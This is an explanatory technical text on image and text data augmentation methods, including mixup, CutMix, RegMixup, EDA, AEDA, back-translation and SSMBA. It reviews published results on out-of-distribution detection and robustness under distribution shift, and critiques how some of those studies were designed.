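$$\text{AUROC}=\mathbb{P}\big(s(x_{\text{in}})>s(x_{\text{out}})\big).$$

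If two familiar images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. A tied pair counts as half. Perfect separation gives 100%, and random scores give about 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering them all by the same amount can improve calibration but does not change the AUROC.

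Yun and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested them on seven outside datasets, five of photographs and two of pure noise. They used the highest predicted probability as the score. The second and third columns are averages calculated from their separate results.

| AUROC (%) | All seven datasets | Five photograph sets | Two noise sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.3 | 86.2 | 90.0 |
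| Mixup | 49.3 | 64.1 | 12.1 |
| Cutout | 68.7 | 84.2 | 30.0 |
| CutMix | 94.4 | 92.3 | 99.8 |

Mixup's average of 49.3%, about the level of random guessing, combines two different results. On photographs, the mixup network did better than chance, though much worse than the standard one. On uniform noise, its AUROC was 0.8%, meaning it was nearly always more confident on noise than on real CIFAR-100 images. Cutout's poor average also comes mostly from the noise sets, since on photographs it was only 2 points below standard training. The photograph column, where CutMix still has a clear lead, is probably the better guide for most uses, because a camera is more likely to capture an unknown object than random noise.

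### RegMixup

Pinto and colleagues attribute mixup's poor detection of unfamiliar images to high uncertainty on familiar ones. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. They took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, made 20 blends of each pair, and recorded the entropy of each prediction. The standard network had low entropy throughout, even halfway between two classes. The mixup network had raised entropy almost everywhere, including near the original images, so high entropy was no longer a useful sign that an image was unfamiliar.

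Their explanation is that a mixup network practically never trains on a completely clean image, because the mixing weight is almost never exactly 0 or 1. This explanation is probably too strong. With $\alpha=0.3$, one image has more than 99% of the weight in over a quarter of blends, so the network sees many nearly clean images.

RegMixup adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

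$$\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\eta\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}_i),\tilde{y}_i).$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ are the blended image and label, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the mixup loss. Pinto and colleagues used $\eta=1$, which gives clean and blended images equal weight. Their training took about 1.5 times as long as standard training, compared with 1.2 times for mixup.

The clean images also make much stronger blending possible. With plain mixup on ImageNet, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 20 reduced validation accuracy from 77.1% to 71.5%. RegMixup was most accurate with $\alpha=20$ on CIFAR-10 and $\alpha=10$ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so most blends were close to an even average. The network therefore learns to be confident about clean images and to split its probability between two classes for heavily mixed ones. In the blending experiment, its entropy was low at both ends of the blend and high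 in between.

The results below are for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. "Mixup or CutMix" is the common training method that alternates between the two.

| | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C (%) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC, SVHN (%) | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
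| Standard training | 96.1 | 76.6 | 88.6 | 96.0 | 86.4 |
| Mixup | 97.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| CutMix | 96.7 | 71.4 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Mixup or CutMix | 97.2 | 77.6 | 89.2 | 83.5 | 90.9 |
| RegMixup | 97.5 | 83.1 | 89.6 | 96.7 | 90.2 |
| AugMix | 96.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 89.0 |

RegMixup improved on both standard training and plain mixup in every column. AugMix was much more accurate than RegMixup on corrupted images, but RegMixup was more accurate under a natural shift, scoring 88.1% on the newly collected images of CIFAR-10.2 against AugMix's 85.9%. On ImageNet, RegMixup raised accuracy on artistic renditions from 36.4% to 39.8%, slightly more than plain mixup's 39.1%. For the ResNet-50 without temperature scaling, RegMixup also reduced mixup's calibration error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 2.9% to 1.4%, while the error on corrupted images stayed about the same.

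On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, alternating mixup and CutMix gave the Wide ResNet 84.1% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for RegMixup. But on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 59.4% for RegMixup. The difference was much smaller on natural shifts, and with a ResNet-50, alternating the two was slightly more accurate than RegMixup on CIFAR-10.2.

Adding the ordinary loss to CutMix in the same way gave mixed results with the Wide ResNet and usually made results worse with the ResNet-50. This would make sense if a CutMix network can already tell composites from ordinary photographs.

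### Does the 2019 ranking hold?

Pinto and colleagues tested two networks on two training sets, with three outside datasets for each, giving twelve comparisons. Mixup had a lower AUROC than standard training in eleven of them, though its AUROC never came close to 50%. CutMix beat mixup in eleven but beat standard training in only six, so its large lead over standard training in the 2019 test was not a general result. RegMixup beat standard training in all twelve, sometimes by as little as 0.1 points.

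The difference in detection scores can't fully explain the change. Pinto and colleagues mostly used a different score from Yun and colleagues, but they also used different networks, outside datasets and mixing strengths. Mixup still did badly even though they picked the type of score that suited each training method. On ImageNet, the training method hardly mattered. With ImageNet-O, a difficult set of outside photographs, the AUROC was 56.0% for standard training, 55.5% for mixup and 57.1% for RegMixup.

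In a broader test, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 detectors that require no retraining to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The eight outside datasets ranged from objects similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detecting unfamiliar images. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, mainly because adversarially trained networks had both low accuracy and low AUROC. Above that level, AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08). Krumpl and colleagues list mixup and CutMix among the strong regularisation methods that compress a network's internal features and make the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. This is further evidence that CutMix is not a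 dependable way to improve detection.

The kind of out-of-distribution image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the images most similar to ImageNet, on which nearly every detector did poorly, the combination's share rose to 33%. A ranking of augmentation methods based on one detector can therefore change with a different detector.

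Some detectors depend on properties of ordinary training that newer recipes change. ReAct, for example, which limits unusually strong internal signals before computing a score, works very well on the original ResNet-50 but much less consistently on networks trained in other ways. For heavily augmented networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics. Two examples are KNN, which measures how far an image's features are from those of its nearest training images, and GRAM, which checks whether features throughout the network relate to each other as they did in training. GRAM lost only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed.

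A detector that is good at identifying unfamiliar images may still miss ordinary mistakes. When Krumpl and colleagues used detection scores to separate correctly classified ImageNet images from misclassified ones, the GRAM score had an AUROC of 50%, no better than chance, while the highest predicted probability reached 85%. But GRAM was much better at separating misclassified ImageNet images from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of 90% compared with 68% for the highest predicted probability. A system that has to flag both its own likely mistakes and unfamiliar objects may therefore need two separate scores.

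## How is text augmented, and when does an edit change the meaning?

Text consists of separate words, so a program can't change a sentence by a tiny amount, as it can when it darkens a photograph. It also can't average "good" and "bad" to get a word halfway between them, as it can average two pixel brightnesses. Small edits to text can also do much more damage. Removing "not" from "the film is not good" reverses the opinion. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019), in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*, add that words with nearly the same meaning are rare, so synonym replacement works for only part of the vocabulary.

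Whether an edit keeps a label correct depends on the task. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" makes a sentiment label (positive or negative) wrong, but a topic label stays correct because the sentence is still about a film. Most text augmentation methods make the same edits for either task.

### EDA's four operations

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, describe four simple edits, loosely inspired by those for images. The name stands for easy data augmentation. For each new copy of a training sentence, the program picks one of the four operations at random and keeps the label. Wei and Zou give this example:

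| Operation | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life. |
| Synonym replacement | replaces $n$ words with synonyms | A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life. |
| Random insertion | inserts a synonym of a random word at a random position, $n$ times | A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life. |
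| Random swap | exchanges two random words, $n$ times | A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life. |
| Random deletion | removes each word with probability $p$ | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. |

The first two operations skip stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". The synonyms come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. The program ignores each word's context, which is probably why "back roads" became "backward road". Random deletion did the most harm here because it removed "comedy", and the sentence now seems to describe a person.

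The number of edits grows with the length $l$ of the sentence, because a long sentence can absorb more changes and still belong to its class:

$$n=\alpha l,\qquad p=\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a 20-word sentence gets two replacements, two insertions or two swaps, or loses an average of two words. Wei and Zou recommend $\alpha=0.05$ with 16 copies of each sentence for a training set of 500 sentences, the same $\alpha$ with 8 copies for 2,000 sentences, and $\alpha=0.1$ with 4 copies for 5,000 or more.

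They also tested each operation separately, with $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5. All four helped when $\alpha$ was small. Replacing or deleting too many words reduced accuracy, and swaps became less useful from $\alpha=0.3$. Insertion tolerated high values best, possibly because it keeps all the original words in order.

In their main experiments, Wei and Zou trained small recurrent and convolutional networks on five tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and customer reviews, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, sorting questions by type, and telling pros from cons. EDA raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, but only from 87.8% to 88.6% with all the data. Wei and Zou expected little improvement for pretrained language models. The results are evidence that EDA helps when examples are scarce, but they don't show whether it helps under distribution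 shift, because the test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences.

### How often does EDA make a label wrong?

Suppose a negative review contains the word "not", and EDA makes 16 copies with $\alpha=0.05$. A quarter of the copies go through random deletion on average, and each of those has a 5% chance of losing the "not":

$$16\times\tfrac{1}{4}\times0.05=0.2.$$

For every five reviews containing one "not", one augmented copy on average loses the word but keeps its old label. With EDA's settings for larger training sets, this happens once for every ten reviews. Correct copies still greatly outnumber wrong ones, which may be why EDA improves average accuracy. But these errors all affect sentences with a negation, so a model could get worse at negation without much effect on its average score.

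Like deletion, random swap can change a text's meaning, even though it keeps every word. If it exchanges the two adjectives in "funny, not dull", the result is "dull, not funny", and the original label is wrong.

To check whether EDA preserves labels, Wei and Zou trained a recurrent network on the pro-and-con task without augmentation. They made nine EDA copies of each test sentence, passed the copies and originals through the network, and plotted the outputs of its last hidden layer in two dimensions. The copies lay close to their originals, so Wei and Zou concluded that most kept their labels.

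This is weak evidence because the plot depends on what the network responds to. If the network ignores "not", a sentence will land in nearly the same place with or without the word. The plot also gives no error rate and covers only one task. Asking people to label a sample of the copies would have been a more direct test.

### Inserting punctuation instead

*AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) avoids most of these problems by adding only punctuation. It inserts a full stop, comma, colon, semicolon, question mark or exclamation mark at random positions in the sentence. The number of insertions is also random, from one up to a third of the sentence's length. One of the paper's copies of the sentence above ends "on the back roads; of life;."

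AEDA keeps every word in its original order, so an augmented copy can't lose a "not". An inserted comma can still reverse the meaning, as when "No good actors appear" becomes "No, good actors appear", but this should be rare. The disadvantage is that AEDA never introduces new words or phrasing.

Karimi and colleagues repeated EDA's five tasks with their own training and test split. The table gives accuracy averaged over both types of network.

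| Training examples | No augmentation (%) | EDA (%) | AEDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| 2,000 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| 5,000 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 86.9 |
| All | 87.9 | 86.3 | 88.4 |

AEDA did best at every training-set size, while EDA reduced accuracy with 2,000 examples or more. The comparison is unfair to EDA, though, because Karimi and colleagues made 16 copies of each sentence regardless of size, two to four times as many as Wei and Zou recommend for the larger sets. Karimi and colleagues suggest that their EDA results are worse than the original ones because the training and test sets differed, but the number of copies could also be a cause.

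They also tested BERT, a pretrained language model, with one augmented copy per sentence. AEDA raised its accuracy on film reviews from 91.1% to 91.8%, compared with 91.0% for EDA. On classifying questions by type, AEDA raised accuracy by 0.2 points, or one question in a test set of 500.

### Translating there and back

Back-translation rephrases a sentence by using a translation program to translate it into another language and then back. Rastogi, Mofid and Hsiao (2020) used this in *Can We Achieve More with Less?* to train classifiers of toxic comments. In one of their examples, "thanks for taking this on" came back as "thank you for taking this". The meaning has shifted a little, but the comment is still not toxic.

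Back-translation can cause larger shifts in meaning. *MixText* (Chen, Yang and Yang, 2020) includes an example from a news report about oil prices, which mentioned fears of a winter fuel shortage. After translation into German and back, the fears were of "a winter slump". After translation into Russian and back, they were about American oil stocks, which the original sentence didn't mention. Both versions are still business news, so the topic label is correct, but both could have the wrong label if the task were to check the report against a list of facts.

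Chen and colleagues made the paraphrases more varied by having the translation program sample its words at random instead of searching for the most probable translation. This probably also leads to more mistakes.

Back-translation can introduce vocabulary that is missing from a small training set. Rastogi and colleagues started with about 30,000 different words. Adding one back-translated copy of each comment raised this to between 31,700 with German and 37,000 with Hindi, though some of the new words may be translation errors. A recurrent network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed toxic comments and false alarms, rose from 0.756 to 0.787 with Spanish back-translation and to 0.771 with EDA. For logistic regression, which ignores word order, EDA did better, scoring 0.736 against 0.708 for Spanish back-translation. Rastogi and colleagues think the two models differed because back-translation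 preserves sentence structure, which only the recurrent network can use. But the comparison was uneven, because they made nine EDA copies of each comment and only one Spanish copy.

### Blanking out words and refilling them

A masked language model predicts missing words from the words on either side. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, use one to rewrite sentences in three steps:

1. Select a share of the tokens (words or parts of words) at random. Blank out 80% of these, replace 10% with random tokens and leave the other 10% alone.
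2. Have the language model reconstruct the sentence by sampling from the words it predicts.
3. Keep the original label, or have a classifier trained on the original data label the new sentence.

Ng and colleagues picture real sentences as a thin surface, or manifold, within the larger space of all possible word sequences. The first step of their method moves a sentence off this surface, and the second brings it back to a different point nearby. EDA has no second step, so many of its copies are not natural English.

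SSMBA can therefore make much heavier edits than EDA. In one set of experiments, Ng and colleagues selected 45% of the tokens. In a 20-token sentence, that is nine tokens, and about seven of them become blanks. The language model receives only the corrupted sentence, not its label, so it could complete "the acting was …" with either "superb" or "dreadful". This is why the third step allows for a new label.

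The new label can be a single class or a probability for each class. On clothing reviews, probabilities worked better than the original labels once the labelling classifier was accurate enough, but a poor classifier's labels hurt performance. A classifier trained on the original data can pass on its mistakes. If it hasn't learned how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, its label won't reflect the change when refilling removes the word. Conditional BERT augmentation, which Ng and colleagues tested for comparison, instead fine-tunes the language model to produce sentences for a given class.

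### Changing the label on purpose

Counterfactual editing changes a text just enough to make a different label correct. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to edit 2,500 film reviews. Each editor had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some changed a rating from 3 to 8 stars out of 10. Others put sarcastic quotation marks around words of praise, or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

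The plot and genre of the film stay the same, so each appears once with a positive label and once with a negative one. If most horror reviews in the original data are negative, a model trained on both versions can no longer use "horror" to predict the sentiment.

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes an older man with glasses raising his eyebrows. The second sentence, "The man has no glasses", contradicts the first. An editor changed it to "The man wears glasses", which follows from the first. Adding or removing a negation was one of the common kinds of edit. EDA makes the same change by accident, but here it is useful because the label changes too.

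The label's accuracy still depends on the editor's work. Kaushik and colleagues inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%. For the inference pairs, three other workers checked each label, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. An edited review took about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the whole study cost $10,778. A review also has no single smallest edit. When two people edited the same review, the words they changed overlapped by only about 26% on average. A model could therefore learn editors' habits as new shortcuts, for example if sarcastic quotation marks appear mostly in reviews edited to be negative.

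### Rewriting with a language model

A language model that follows instructions can make such edits much faster. With a different instruction, it can paraphrase a text or change its style while keeping the label. Either way, the label is correct only if the model followed the instruction.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested whether edits meant to flip a text's label actually do so. They generated the edits with five language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using two prompting methods. Ninety native English speakers then chose the correct label for a sample of the edited texts. They judged that between 42% and 73% of the edits to film reviews had flipped the sentiment, depending on the model and the prompt. The range was 62% to 87% for news topics, and all the sampled edits succeeded for natural language inference. Each percentage is based on only 45 texts,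 so small differences mean little. One of the two largest models had the lowest percentage, so using a larger model doesn't guarantee that more edits will flip the label.

Giving all the edited film reviews the opposite label would make between 27% and 58% of the labels wrong. EDA's lost negations look minor in comparison. Paraphrasing is probably safer than editing a review to flip its label, because the model doesn't have to find the words that decide the label, but these figures don't cover paraphrasing.

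Wang and colleagues tested 15 models as judges of the edits. Even the best type of judge, a model unrelated to the one making the edits and not specially trained on the task, differed from people's flip rates by an average of about 23 percentage points. On film reviews, judges usually counted too many flips. (The paper's definition of the difference implies the opposite, but that would put some rates above 100%.) The team concludes that people still need to be involved in the checking.

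Retrying failed edits can raise the share that change a classifier's prediction, but not necessarily the share with correct labels. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text repeatedly until the classifier's prediction changes. After each failed attempt, it receives feedback, such as a written criticism or a list of the words that mattered most. On news topics, written feedback raised the success rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to 90%, compared with 42 to 64% for three earlier methods. However, an edit counts as a success even if it exploits a mistake in the classifier and leaves the true topic unchanged, and retrying gives such edits more chances to be accepted.

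### Mixing two texts

Mixup can't average two words, but it can average the numbers that a network uses to represent them. A network first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Guo and colleagues add zeros to the shorter of two sentences until both have the same length, then blend them position by position. If $B_t^i$ is the embedding of word $t$ in sentence $i$, then

$$\tilde{B}_t=\lambda B_t^i+(1-\lambda)B_t^j,$$

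and the labels blend in the same way as for images.

Blending the word embeddings of "a moving story" with those of "dull and far too long" pairs "a" with "dull", "moving" with "and", and "story" with "far". The remaining words, "too" and "long", are blended with zeros. The pairs don't depend on grammar or meaning, and the blended embeddings usually correspond to no real word.

Guo and colleagues tried a second version, which passes each sentence through most of the network and blends the two final summaries instead. When the networks learned their embeddings from scratch, both versions raised accuracy on all five tasks, by 0.5 to 4 points. When the embeddings were fixed, both lowered it on one film-review task, by 1 to 3 points. Mixup may not account for all of these differences, because Guo and colleagues switched off two other safeguards against memorising in the networks trained with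 it. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes another variant, which uses a separate mixing weight for every number in every embedding.

*Manifold Mixup* (2018) gives a general procedure for blending examples inside a network. Each training step picks a layer at random from a chosen set, runs two mini-batches up to that layer, blends their activations and labels, and passes the blended activations through the remaining layers. If the set contains only the input layer, this is ordinary mixup.

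Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to BERT, which has 12 layers, and called it TMix. Let $h_m^i$ be the signals at layer $m$ for text $i$. TMix computes

$$\tilde{h}_m=\lambda h_m^i+(1-\lambda)h_m^j$$

and passes the result through the layers above. Chen and colleagues replace $\lambda$ with $1-\lambda$ whenever it is below one half, so the first text always has at least half of the weight.

TMix blends at layer 7, 9 or 12, because earlier research found that these layers represent grammar and meaning. With ten labelled examples per class, this raised accuracy on news topics from 69.5% to 74.1%. Blending in the lowest layers gave 69.3%, no better than ordinary training, and blending at layers 3 and 4 gave 70.4%. With 2,500 examples per class, TMix's gain shrank to 0.2 points. Like EDA, TMix is therefore mainly useful when labels are scarce, at least on ordinary test sets.

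The labels of blended texts are hard to check because people can't read a blend of BERT's internal representations the way they can see a faint cat over a dog in a mixup image. Accuracy after training is the only practical evidence that the blended labels are right.

### Why cutout and CutMix have only loose counterparts

Deleting words is the nearest text equivalent of cutout. Random deletion moves the later words forward. Word dropout, which Ng and colleagues tested on translation, instead sets the embeddings of random words to zero and keeps the other words in position, which is closer to cutout's blank square. But neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so a network can often recognise a cat with a square missing, whereas a sentence's meaning may depend on a word that appears only once.

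The nearest equivalent of CutMix replaces a span of words with a span from another text. Cutting at random points usually breaks the grammar. Karimi and colleagues mention a more careful method that swaps sentence fragments only if they belong to the same category.

CutMix's area rule works even less well for text than for images. Suppose a program keeps nine words of a positive review and adds "a complete waste" from a negative one. By word count, the new label is 75% positive, but most readers would call the review negative. Area in a photograph is at least somewhat related to how much of an object is visible, whereas a few words can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

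The table compares the methods, with language-model edits divided by whether they are meant to keep or change the label.

| Method | What it changes | What it assumes about the label | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | a few random words or their order | random word edits leave it correct | almost nothing beyond a synonym dictionary |
| AEDA | punctuation | it doesn't depend on punctuation | almost nothing |
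| Back-translation | the wording of the whole text | translation keeps whatever it depends on | two translations per copy |
| SSMBA | often a large share of the words | the refilled words still fit it, or a classifier can supply a new one | running a masked language model, and sometimes training a classifier |
| Language-model paraphrase | wording and style | the model kept the relevant meaning | running a large model, plus checks by people |
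| Counterfactual editing by people | ideally, only what decides the label | the editor really changed it | about five minutes and $0.65 per review, plus checks |
| Counterfactual editing by a language model | ideally, only what decides the label | the model really changed it | running a large model, possibly several times, plus checks by people |
| Text mixup | embeddings or hidden signals | it changes in proportion to the blend | little computation, but access to the inside of the network |
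| Word dropout | the embeddings of random words | the remaining words still determine it | almost nothing |
| Span replacement with mixed labels | a phrase | it follows the share of words from each text | little, unless the fragments have to match |

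## Do text augmentations help on unfamiliar text?

Most text classifiers now start from a pretrained language model, which was trained on far more text than augmentation could add. Wei and Zou expected EDA to bring little benefit to such models, because an earlier study had found a negligible effect on one such model.

### EDA and back-translation on pretrained models

Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested this expectation on BERT and two later models, XLNet and RoBERTa. They used six datasets covering tasks such as judging sentiment, sorting questions by type and natural language inference. Training sets ranged from 500 examples to the full dataset, which had at most 8,700.

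They also refined both methods. Their version of EDA replaces a word only with a synonym of the same part of speech, so "back" in "back the government" can't become "rear". For back-translation, they translated each sentence into German, translated it back into six English versions and kept the one that differed most from the original. They tried 30 combinations of settings for each method and for training without augmentation. They then trained 20 times with the best settings and averaged the results of the ten runs that did best on validation data.

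The table gives the gain from the better of the two methods, averaged over the six datasets.

| Training examples | BERT (points) | XLNet (points) | RoBERTa (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.13 | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 3,000 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| All | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Wei and Zou's recurrent networks gained 3.8 points from EDA with 500 examples. BERT gained less, and much of its gain comes from one dataset, MNLI. Without MNLI, every figure in the BERT column would be well below 1 point. The comparison even favours augmentation slightly, because two augmentation methods together had twice as many tuning runs as ordinary training.

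Longpre and colleagues suggest that models already learn from pretraining what these edits would add. A classifier trained on synonyms and paraphrases learns that different words and sentence structures can go with the same label. A pretrained model has already learned from general text that "dull" and "tedious" occur in similar contexts, so it needs fewer labelled examples of each. Consistent with this, BERT, which had the least pretraining of the three models, gained the most from augmentation.

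They also looked at film reviews that a recurrent network classified correctly only with augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. These reviews had unusual words and odd phrasing. A sample of 100 contained 206 words that appeared in no other reviews, compared with an average of 116 for random samples of the same size. Augmentation and pretraining therefore seem to help with some of the same difficulties. But the three pretrained models also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of more pretraining.

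On this account, augmentation might still help a pretrained model on a new domain if the pretraining text contained little of that domain. Longpre and colleagues did not test this, because their test examples came from the same datasets as their training examples. The main results for EDA, AEDA and TMix in the previous section have the same limitation. Much of the best-known evidence for text augmentation therefore doesn't show whether it helps under distribution shift.

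### EDA on new questions and sentence pairs

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested EDA on pretrained models under distribution shift. For natural language inference, they trained RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and an equal number of EDA-altered copies. They then tested it on three other datasets, divided into ten parts. With EDA, average accuracy across these parts rose from 61.7% to 63.1%, while accuracy on SNLI itself fell from 89.6% to 87.2%.

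The whole gain came from one collection, HANS, which tests whether models assume that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. With EDA, average accuracy on its three parts rose from 46.1% to 50.7%. On the seven parts outside HANS, which cover areas such as logic, word meaning and distracting phrases, it was 68.4% without EDA and 68.5% with it. Replacing or deleting words in a pair reduces the overlap but keeps the label, so EDA probably weakened this shortcut. Longpre and colleagues similarly explain BERT's gain on MNLI, where the word "not" can give away the label and random edits may spread such clues more evenly.

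EDA did not help with question answering. Gokhale and colleagues trained BERT to find answers in passages, applied EDA to the questions, and tested on six other datasets, including biomedical texts and school textbooks. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 32.9% to 32.4%, and it rose on only one of the six datasets. Adding five more real question datasets to the training data raised the share to 42.7%. EDA's failure resembles that of image augmentations on French storefronts, because shuffling a few words in a question doesn't produce a biomedical passage.

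They also altered the SNLI test sentences. The EDA-trained model did better than the ordinary one when some words were replaced with WordNet synonyms (80.2% against 77.0%), but worse when letters were swapped within words (77.7% against 81.3%). EDA uses WordNet synonyms and doesn't introduce misspellings, so this fits the finding for image corruptions that augmentation helps most against changes it resembles. The fit isn't perfect, because the EDA-trained model also did slightly worse (80.7% against 81.9%) when the replacements were words with similar embeddings.

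### SSMBA across kinds of reviews and writing

Ng and colleagues designed SSMBA, which blanks out words and has a language model refill them, with new domains in mind. They trained a separate model on each domain and tested it on all the others. The shifts differ in kind:

- Amazon reviews: from one product category to another, such as between the ten largest categories or between types of clothing
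- Yelp reviews: from one group of restaurants to another
- film reviews: between excerpts that average 11 tokens and full reviews that average 296
- MNLI: between ten genres of written and spoken English
- ANLI: between three rounds of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool existing models, each round harder than the last

For the reviews, they trained recurrent and convolutional networks from scratch. For MNLI and ANLI, they fine-tuned RoBERTa.

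| Accuracy on other domains (%) | Reviews, recurrent | Reviews, convolutional | MNLI, RoBERTa | ANLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 66.2 | 67.6 | 80.6 | 43.8 |
| EDA | 63.6 | 65.7 | 80.3 | 42.8 |
| Conditional BERT | 66.6 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 43.5 |
| Back-translation | 66.5 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 42.9 |
| SSMBA | 67.3 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 43.8 |

The review datasets and network types give ten comparisons with ordinary training. SSMBA did better in nine and tied in the other, while EDA did worse in nine. EDA also reduced accuracy on the training domains, for example from 70.2% to 67.6% for the recurrent networks. Most of the datasets use ratings from 1 to 5 stars, and losing a word can change a star rating more easily than a positive or negative label. The training sets were also large, with about 25,000 reviews or more, and EDA is mainly useful for small ones.

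SSMBA's gains on familiar and unfamiliar domains are similar. On MNLI, for example, it added 1.4 points on the training genres and 1.8 on the others. It therefore made the models more accurate overall but not much less sensitive to the shift. The clearest exception is the film reviews, where the convolutional network gained 2.6 points on reviews of a different length and nothing on reviews of the length it was trained on.

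Some of the gain on reviews may come indirectly from pretraining, because a pretrained RoBERTa refilled the blanks for networks that weren't pretrained. This can't easily explain the improvement on MNLI, where the same version of RoBERTa was used both to refill the blanks and as the classifier.

SSMBA isn't very sensitive to its settings on reviews. When Ng and colleagues varied the share of corrupted tokens in reviews of baby clothes, the gain was largest at 45%, but some remained at 95%. SSMBA also helped at almost every training-set size they tried, including those below 100 reviews. On natural language inference, however, heavy corruption made models worse than no augmentation, presumably because the label depends on the exact relation between two sentences.

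Text augmentation had mixed results in machine translation. Ng and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores similarity to a reference translation from 0 to 100. A system trained to translate German medical texts into English scored 57.0 on medical texts but 10.2 on the Koran, software files, film subtitles and legal texts. SSMBA raised the score on these unfamiliar texts to 10.7 but lowered the score on medical texts to 54.9. For translation from German into Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 speakers, it raised the score on blogs from 12.2 to 14.7. Word dropout, the text method closest to cutout, did not improve translation of unfamiliar text in either case.

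### The BOSS benchmark

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that earlier tests used shifts that were too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks. Each has one large dataset for training and three others for testing under shift:

- Sentiment: from Amazon reviews to tweets (SemEval), film reviews (SST) and sentences chosen to mislead sentiment models (DynaSent)
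- Toxicity: from ordinary online comments to adversarially altered ones, implicit hate speech and machine-generated statements
- Natural language inference: from MNLI to contracts (ContractNLI) and two sets of deliberately difficult pairs (ANLI and WANLI)
- Recognising names: from Wikipedia to news, legal documents and social media
- Question answering: from Wikipedia passages to news, web search results and questions written to fool a model

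They compared plain fine-tuning with five methods meant to improve robustness, mostly using T5, another pretrained language model. The table leaves out two of these methods and the three tasks where EDA doesn't apply or gives unreliable results. FreeLB adds small adversarial changes to the word embeddings during training.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain fine-tuning | EDA | FreeLB | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
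| Amazon reviews (training source) | 90.9 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 90.2 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 46.4 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| SemEval | 49.9 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| SST | 75.2 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 76.2 |
| MNLI (training source) | 89.4 | 65.6 | 89.8 | 89.7 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 34.5 | 36.1 | 36.5 |
| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 46.4 | 63.6 | 62.9 |

In sentiment analysis, EDA raised accuracy on Amazon reviews by 0.7 points but lowered average accuracy on the other three datasets by about the same amount, so a test on Amazon reviews alone would have made it look helpful.

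The inference results for EDA are harder to trust. The 24-point drop on MNLI is so much larger than in Ng and colleagues' experiments that something probably went wrong in training. The 9-point gain on contracts may also be an accident. Two other models not trained on MNLI both scored 46.3% on ContractNLI, which is probably what a model gets by giving every pair the same answer. For toxicity, the paper reports the same four scores for EDA as for plain fine-tuning, but another of its tables has different scores for plain fine-tuning, so those results are weak evidence about EDA.

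Yuan and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning remains a strong baseline and that no method helps consistently, even within one task. FreeLB did best, with gains on more than half of the datasets.

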